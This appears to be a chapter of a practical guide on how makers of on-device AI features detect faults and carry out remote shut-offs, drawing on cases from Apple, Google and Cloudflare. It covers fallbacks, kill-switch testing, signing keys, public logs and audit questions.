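> Translation runs on your phone and works without a connection for at least 30 days after your phone last renewed its permission with us. The app shows the date when offline use ends, and you can extend it by connecting for a few seconds. If your phone runs low on storage, it may delete the model, and you will need a connection to download it again. We will turn off a version of the model only if we find that it gives dangerously wrong translations, exposes private information or breaks the law. We will not turn it off to make you buy a new phone or a more expensive plan. If it is safe to wait, we will email you 30 days before we turn it off. Otherwise, we will turn it off at once and email you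 the reason within 24 hours. A phone that is offline may keep using the faulty version for up to 32 days. Your saved translations and the phrasebook will still work while translation is off. We will not send your text to a server unless you agree. If we turn translation off, you can cancel free of charge within 30 days of our email or the shut-off, whichever is later, and we will refund the time you have paid for but not used. Your phone contacts us about once a day. We receive its network address, a device key and the version of the model, but never what you translate.

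A free caption app whose flag always fails open needs a different promise:

> Captions will keep working offline for as long as your phone can run this app. If we find a dangerous fault, we will turn off all but basic captions the next time your phone connects, and the app will show the reason. We cannot warn you about a new fault while you are offline, so please confirm anything important, such as a medicine or a dose, in writing.

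## Carrying out a shut-off

A maker that promises to turn off a dangerous model immediately has to decide beforehand who will investigate a fault, who will sign the order and what users will get instead. In practice, companies can spend weeks or months investigating a fault before they order a shut-off.

### Apple's and Google's shut-offs by date

Apple suspended its AI summaries of news notifications in January 2025, and Google disabled Take a Message on the Pixel 4 and 5 a year later. The BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* reports Apple's suspension, and Android Central's *Google disables Take a Message on older Pixel phones* gives the date of Google's announcement.

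| | Apple's news summaries | Google's Take a Message |
|---|---|---|
| First known complaint | December 2024, from the BBC | September 2025, from a Pixel 5 owner on Reddit |
| First response | January 2025, a promise of clearer labels | January 2026, a statement that Google was investigating |
| Shut-off announced | Mid-January 2025, in test releases | 28 January 2026 |
| How the order reached devices | A system update, public from 27 January 2025 | Google did not say |
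| Return | Mid-2025, in a test release of iOS 26 | Not on the Pixel 4 or 5 by April 2026 |

Apple described news summaries as "temporarily unavailable" in the release notes for iOS 18.3, which MacRumors' *Apple Releases iOS 18.3 With Visual Intelligence and Notification Summary Improvements* (2025) reprints. Apple announced no measure to stop them on iPhones that stayed on an earlier version of iOS 18, so those phones presumably kept summarising the news unless their owners turned the summaries off.

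Nobody outside Apple knows how many phones that was. MacRumors' *iOS 18 Installed on 76% of iPhones* (2025) cites Apple's January 2025 figure that 76% of iPhones introduced in the previous four years had iOS 18. The other 24% weren't at risk, because iOS 17 never had the summaries. A useful figure would be the percentage of phones with the summaries that were updated to iOS 18.3.

The Pixel 4 and 5 no longer receive system updates, so Google couldn't use one, but it could have updated the Phone app or changed a setting on a server. When Take a Message reached India in May 2026, Android Authority suspected that a "server-side switch" helped decide who got it (*Pixel's Take a Message feature just expanded to a major new market*, 2026). Google may well have used the same switch in January, but it hasn't confirmed this.

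Either method needs an internet connection. Google's *Handle your missed or declined calls with Take a Message feature* states that Take a Message itself uses neither Wi-Fi nor mobile data. A Pixel 4a with a phone signal but no data connection could therefore have kept answering calls, and perhaps leaking audio, after Google ordered the shut-off.

Take a Message hasn't returned to these phones. Android Authority (2026) listed the Pixel 6 as the oldest supported series in April 2026. It is less clear whether the newer Call Screen, which Google disabled at the same time, has returned.

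### Learning of the fault

A maker who can't see local conversations has to rely on complaints, crash counts and samples that users volunteer. Google's *Learn how Take a Message keeps your calls private* explains that users can listen to a recorded call and then choose to send Google the recording, the transcript and diagnostic logs. Google stores them without identifiers, which protects users but makes it harder for engineers to ask them follow-up questions.

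User reports are most useful when the user can see the fault. *OnePlus Turns Off AI Writer Feature In Notes App After Inconsistent Behaviour* (Arora, 2025) reports that OnePlus switched off AI Writer, a Notes tool that used both local and cloud processing, in December 2025 after about two days of complaints about odd text. The audio leak in Take a Message, a feature of Pixel's Phone app, was harder to notice because the caller heard it and the phone's owner didn't. 9to5Google's *Rare bug with Pixel Phone app 'Take a Message'* counted at least six reports between September and January, and nobody corroborated the first one until mid-November.

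The maker should accept reports from people who don't own the device, such as callers, or publishers whose headlines a model rewrites. Support staff often divide the number of complaints by the number of phones and wrongly conclude that the fault is too rare to matter. Six complaints may mean there were six leaks, or thousands, most of which nobody traced to the feature. Because of this mistake, weeks pass between the first complaint and the assignment of an engineer.

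### Reproducing it

9to5Google could not reproduce the leak on a Pixel 10 Pro, a Pixel 7 Pro or a Pixel 4a, although one Pixel 4a owner had triggered it twice. Android Authority's *Weird bug on Pixel's Phone app might be leaking your audio* (2026) reports that an owner who reproduced the leak saw the microphone indicator come on. Engineers should ask an owner who has reproduced the leak for their model, app and operating system versions, carrier and settings, then test with that combination instead of on a clean new phone.

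Language models add a further difficulty, because the same prompt can produce different answers. If a model invents a fact in one summary out of 200, an engineer who tries the prompt 20 times has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. The engineer would need about 600 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault.

A team that gives up too early closes the complaint as "cannot reproduce" while similar ones keep arriving. If the possible harm is serious, such as a live microphone, the maker should disable the feature before anyone has reproduced the fault. If the maker is wrong, users lose the feature for a few days.

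### Finding the affected versions and choosing the scope

Once engineers can trigger the fault, they should run the same test on every version still in use, including older models, each LoRA block and each type of accelerator. If they test only the version in the first complaint, the maker will learn of any other faulty versions from complaints about devices that the order didn't cover.

Google's order may have been too narrow. Android Central describes reports from the Pixel 4 to the Pixel 10, but Google confirmed the fault only on a "very small subset" of Pixel 4 and 5 devices. The Pixel 10 owner may have had a different problem, or answered the call by accident. A maker should keep every report from outside the shut-off's scope open until someone has explained it.

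The order was also broad in that it covered the newer Call Screen, although the complaints concerned Take a Message. According to Google's *Take a Message combines the best of Call Screen and Call Notes*, the two features use the same spam detection model. They may also share the code that handles the microphone, in which case leaving Call Screen on would have been reckless.

Apple disabled summaries for entertainment apps as well as news apps, though 9to5Mac's *This small iOS 18.3 feature removal is a mystery to me* argues that only news summaries had caused trouble. Disabling a feature too broadly brings complaints from people for whom it worked well. Apple could accept that risk because users still got the full alert.

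### Choosing the fallback

| Fallback | Works offline? | When it suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| An older model | Yes, if the device still has it | The fault is new | The old version has the same fault, or another one that the update repaired |
| A path without AI | Usually | The original alert, call or text is still there | Nobody has tested this path for years |
| A cloud model | No | The fault is in the local weights and the user agrees to upload data | Private data leaves the device |
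| Nothing | Yes | Any substitute would be dangerous | People who depend on the feature have no replacement |

Even a simple fallback can move private data off the phone. Google told Pixel 4 and 5 owners that they could use manual or automatic Call Screening or their carrier's voicemail instead of Take a Message. Take a Message stores recordings on the phone, whereas a carrier normally keeps voicemail on its own servers. An owner who had chosen Take a Message for privacy might want to know that before switching.

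The privacy problem is worst when a local feature starts using the cloud without notice. Google made this change to Pixel Screenshots, which summarises and searches a user's screenshots, though not as part of a shut-off. Google's store had advertised the app's information as "private, secure and available without an internet connection". According to 9to5Google's *Pixel Screenshots no longer exclusively uses on-device AI* (2026), a June 2026 update allowed cloud processing and changed a setting from "Search your screenshots with on-device AI" to "Search your screenshots with AI".

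Android Authority's *Google just made me turn off my favorite Pixel feature* complains that its columnist learned of the change from a news article. Google had sent no notification and hadn't mentioned it in the release notes. 9to5Google assumes that the data goes to Private AI Compute, a sealed system that Google says it can't look into. That may protect the data well, but it isn't what the user had agreed to.

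A maker should ask for this permission when the user first sets up the feature, for example, "If we ever have to switch off the model on your phone, may we use our servers instead?" A deaf user who agrees will then keep live captions during a shut-off, as long as the phone is online, and won't have to answer a question in the middle of a conversation. Anyone who hasn't answered should get a fallback that runs on the device. Samsung offers one switch that turns off cloud processing for all its Galaxy AI features, and a fallback should follow such a setting.

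Pixel Screenshots can still process an image locally when the phone is offline. If a maker copied that design for a shut-off, a phone that lost its connection would return to the withdrawn model. Testers can check for this fault by sending the shut-off order to a phone, switching on airplane mode and using the feature. They can detect silent uploads by comparing the phone's network traffic before and after the order.

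### Testing the order

An order to turn something off can do more damage than the original fault, as happened on 5 December 2025 at Cloudflare, a company that delivers and filters traffic for many websites. According to Cloudflare (2025), engineers were gradually raising a memory limit to protect customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability, but an internal testing tool couldn't handle the new limit. Nobody needed the tool at the time, so the engineers turned it off with a kill switch that reaches every server within seconds.

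Cloudflare had used the kill switch several times before, but this was the first time it had used it on an "execute" rule, which starts another set of rules. The older version of its software correctly skipped the rule, but then failed when it looked for the result the rule would have produced. The bug had been in the code for years. The outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected websites that accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic.

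Cloudflare's engineers had followed the standard procedure, but the company was "burned by a system designed to improve reliability", according to Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025). A phone could fail in the same way if a messaging app expects a summary and crashes when the runtime correctly returns nothing. Testers should therefore check the model and every app, widget and background task that uses its answers.

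Cloudflare's alarms went off within three minutes, and every server had the correction a minute after engineers reversed the change. A phone maker can't recover that fast. If phones fetch settings once a day, many will keep the bad order for hours after the maker withdraws it, and an app that crashes at startup may never fetch the correction.

According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the company already released software to its employees first, then to growing percentages of customers, and automatically returned to the old version if the measurements looked wrong. It hadn't released changes to settings this way, and promised to start. About half a year later, Cloudflare announced that it had finished the work that would have prevented the December outage.

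A maker can test a disable order on its staff's phones, then on 1% of devices, before sending it to the rest. In the fleet of one million phones used earlier, holding the order back from 99% of them for an hour adds about 41,000 device-days of exposure to the fault. A day of testing does little harm if the fault is clumsy summaries. If the feature is leaking microphone audio, an hour on 1% of phones is probably enough to catch a crash at startup, and the maker should accept the remaining risk.

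### Publishing it and counting the devices that obeyed

When the maker sets the flag to disable a model version, it should at the same time stop offering that version for download, refuse to renew licenses for it and stop extending its expiry date. If different teams run these systems, one of them may not hear about the order. The maker can spot this when new installations of the withdrawn version appear after the shut-off.

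The easiest mistake in measuring a shut-off is to use the wrong denominator. In the same fleet, a flag would disable 90% of all the phones within a day, 97% within a week and 99% within 30 days. A maker who divides by only the phones that have made contact since the order will get 100% on the first day and every day after. A figure that starts near 100% and stays there is a sign of this mistake.

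The maker should calculate the proportion of devices shut off out of all those that installed the faulty version and haven't replaced it. Some of these devices are broken or unused, so the maker should also report how many haven't made contact for 90 days. It should list devices whose license must have expired in a separate column, because it presumes they have stopped running the feature but has no report from them.

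### Telling users

Apple put its notice where people would look for the missing feature. On iOS 18.3, the settings page for summaries showed "Temporarily Unavailable" under the affected apps, according to 9to5Mac. Google announced its shut-off in a support forum, which many people who keep a five-year-old phone for calls never read. A community manager posted the announcement, according to Android Authority's *Google disables Take a Message on some Pixel phones*.

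A notice about a leak should also cover what may already have leaked. Owners of a Pixel 4 or 5 needed to know that callers might have heard them at home at any time since the feature arrived, so they could think back over their calls. A forum post is unlikely to be enough where the law requires a notice.

Outdated instructions also cause trouble. One of Google's help pages limited Take a Message to the Pixel 6 and later, while *Learn how Take a Message keeps your calls private* still listed it as available on all Pixel phones with Android 11 and later, which includes the Pixel 4 and 5. An owner who read only that page might reinstall the app or reset the phone to recover the feature. Support staff will get repeated questions about a "missing" button.

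Makers are often vague about when a feature will return. When Google paused Daily Hub, a personalised AI digest on the Pixel 10, in September 2025, 9to5Google (2025) could report only that it would come back "when it's ready". That is better than giving a date and missing it, but a more useful notice would name the test the repair has to pass and the date of the maker's next progress report, to be published even if there is no progress.

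### Repairing the model and switching it back on

A maker under pressure may respond to a complaint without fixing the underlying fault. Apple first responded to the BBC's complaint by promising to make clearer which summaries came from AI. Clearer labels would tell readers that AI wrote a false headline, but would not make the headline accurate. Apple's model then wrote an inaccurate summary of a Washington Post alert, and Apple suspended the feature. If the same complaint recurs after an update, that is a sign that the update did not fix the fault.

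Engineers should save every confirmed report as a test and run the repaired model against all of them, on the hardware where each fault occurred. They also need to measure the model's ordinary quality, because training it to avoid one mistake may cause others. The repaired model must have a new version number, or the disable order will stop it too.

Before repairing a feature it has shut off, the maker should set an acceptable error rate, so that nobody is tempted to fit the standard to the result. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, demanded that Apple's summaries stay off until there was "zero risk" of an inaccurate headline, but no maker can meet that standard with a language model. Jonathan Bright of the Alan Turing Institute told the BBC that, apart from human oversight, firms had no systematic way to guarantee that a model would never invent things.

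Complaints stop as soon as the feature is off, so their absence is a poor guide to whether the model is ready to be turned back on. A maker that turns it back on everywhere because complaints have stopped will see them return within days. The maker should turn the model back on in stages, as it turned it off, starting with people who ask for it.

Apple made the summaries optional when it brought them back. Miller's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps* describes a setup screen with a warning in red that a summary may change a headline's meaning, and a way to report bad summaries to Apple. The reporting option is useful because Apple can't see the summaries itself. The warning is less useful, since a reader who checks every summary against the article might as well have had the full alert.

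Some features are never restored to the devices that lost them. According to iDrop News' *AI News Summaries Return in iOS 26 Beta 4*, news summaries stayed off for the rest of the iOS 18 cycle, so anyone who kept iOS 18 did not get them back. The Pixel 4 and 5 no longer get Android updates, and Google may have decided that a repair wasn't worth the work. That can be reasonable, but the maker should then announce that the removal is permanent and stop calling it a pause.

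### Drills, approval and limits

Cloudflare found that its own security slowed recovery from its outages in November and December 2025, because staff couldn't get into the tools they needed. In November, customers without an active session couldn't log in to change their settings, because the login page depended on Turnstile, a Cloudflare product that was also down. Cloudflare promised more frequent training exercises and emergency access that doesn't depend on the systems it is meant to repair.

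A maker of on-device AI can rehearse a shut-off without taking anything from users. It can ship a tiny decoy model that has no other function and switch it off remotely twice a year. Each drill shows how many devices have disabled the decoy after one, seven and 30 days. The decoy has to use the same runtime, flag and license as the real models, or the results will be a poor guide to a real shut-off.

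Switching off the decoy can't reveal a crash in an app that depends on a real model, so the maker should also switch off each real feature on staff phones, with every fallback, since Cloudflare's switch failed on the one type of rule that nobody had tried it on. At least one drill should start at night, with a key holder on holiday and the company's login system unavailable.

Two people should approve an order before it reaches the whole fleet. The runtime can enforce this by having each device generate a random number from 0 to 99 at setup. A device carries out an order with one signature only if its number is 0, while orders with two signatures apply to every device. One engineer can then start the test immediately on about 1% of devices while someone finds the second signer.

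The device should keep the same number for every order. If it drew a new one each time, a person with a single key could disable about 63% of the fleet by publishing 100 orders in a row. With fixed numbers, the same owners test every order, so the maker might let each device draw again once a year.

Requiring a second signature delays an urgent order, and an hour spent looking for the signer adds as much exposure as an hour of testing. If five people in different time zones hold keys and any two of them can sign, the wait should be short. The second person also has to read the order. If approvals arrive within seconds of every request, the second signers are approving out of habit and their signatures no longer protect anyone.

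Two approvers can still miss a mistake in an order's scope, such as an empty version field that the runtime reads as "all versions". The runtime should reject an order with an empty field, and each order should name one model or one feature. The publishing system can estimate how many devices the order will stop and hold the order if that number is far above the one the signers entered. The same limits should apply to automated orders. Cloudflare (2026) reports that the change behind its outage of 20 February 2026 was an attempt to automate the removal of customers' network addresses.

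### A stolen key or a coerced order

Someone who steals the signing keys can turn off a working scam detector or turn a faulty model back on. Turning a model back on is almost never urgent, so the runtime should always require two signatures for it, even for a test group. Different people should hold the two keys on separate secure devices, so that a thief who breaks into one server doesn't get both.

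The maker also needs a recovery key that devices already trust, kept offline and able only to replace the everyday keys. Staff should practise using it and record how long the new keys take to reach devices. A phone that is offline when the everyday keys are stolen is safe from the thief's orders until it reconnects. It should then check for replacement keys before it reads any order.

Signatures don't protect against coercion, because authorized people who are coerced still sign orders with valid keys. A government might demand that a maker turn off translation in one region during protests. An executive might press staff to leave a dangerous model running until after a product launch.

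A public log makes this harder to hide. The runtime would accept an order only if it came with proof that the maker had entered it in the log, much as browsers check that website certificates appear in public logs. Journalists and researchers could then see that translation had been turned off in one region. If every device downloads the same file and checks whether the order applies to it, the maker also can't secretly send an order to one person's phone.

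Publishing a shut-off order may tell attackers where the fault is, so the log entry could give the model, region and time at once and the technical reason some weeks later. A log can't stop a government that doesn't mind being seen, or reveal an order that an executive prevented. To make it harder for executives to block orders, the maker should let the safety team publish a shut-off order without a manager's approval and require anyone who overrules the team to sign a written reason.

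### A one-page test for a reviewer

An auditor, a regulator or a company buying a thousand phones can ask these questions.

| Question | Evidence to demand |
|---|---|
| Can someone who doesn't own the device report a fault? | The last five such reports, with the dates when they arrived and when an engineer began work |
| Can staff test the oldest device still in use? | A demonstration on that device |
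| Does an order also stop downloads, renewals and extensions? | A failed attempt to install the withdrawn version on a new device |
| Does the model stay off after a restart in airplane mode? | A demonstration, including widgets and background tasks |
| What replaces the model, and where does the user's data go? | Network traffic recorded before and after the order |
| Has the maker switched off this feature before? | The record of the last drill, including what failed |
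| How many devices can one person switch off? | A test device rejecting an order that exceeds the limit |
| How would the maker replace a stolen key? | The time it took in the last drill |
| Who can delay a shut-off? | The written rule, and every signed reason for a delay |
| What must a repair achieve before the model returns? | A standard dated before the repair began |

The maker should also report the following figures for its last real shut-off or, if it has never had one, for a drill. The example values describe the fleet of one million phones with a disable flag and a seven-day lease.

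| Figure | How to count it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Share disabled after 1 day | Devices that reported stopping, divided by all that had the faulty version | 90% |
| Share disabled after 7 days | The same, with expired leases listed separately | 97% reported, 3% presumed |
| Share disabled after 30 days | The same | 99% reported, 1% presumed |
| Silent devices | Devices with no contact for 90 days after the order | 10,000 |
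| Lockouts | Devices that have lost a healthy feature because they couldn't complete a check, on an ordinary day | 30,000 |
| Healthy devices that the order stopped | Devices inside the scope that later proved not to have the fault | Depends on the order |

The reviewer should ask for the raw counts as well as the percentages, and repeat at least one demonstration on a phone bought from a shop. If the maker has no figures because it has never run a drill, the reviewer should record the off-switch as untested.
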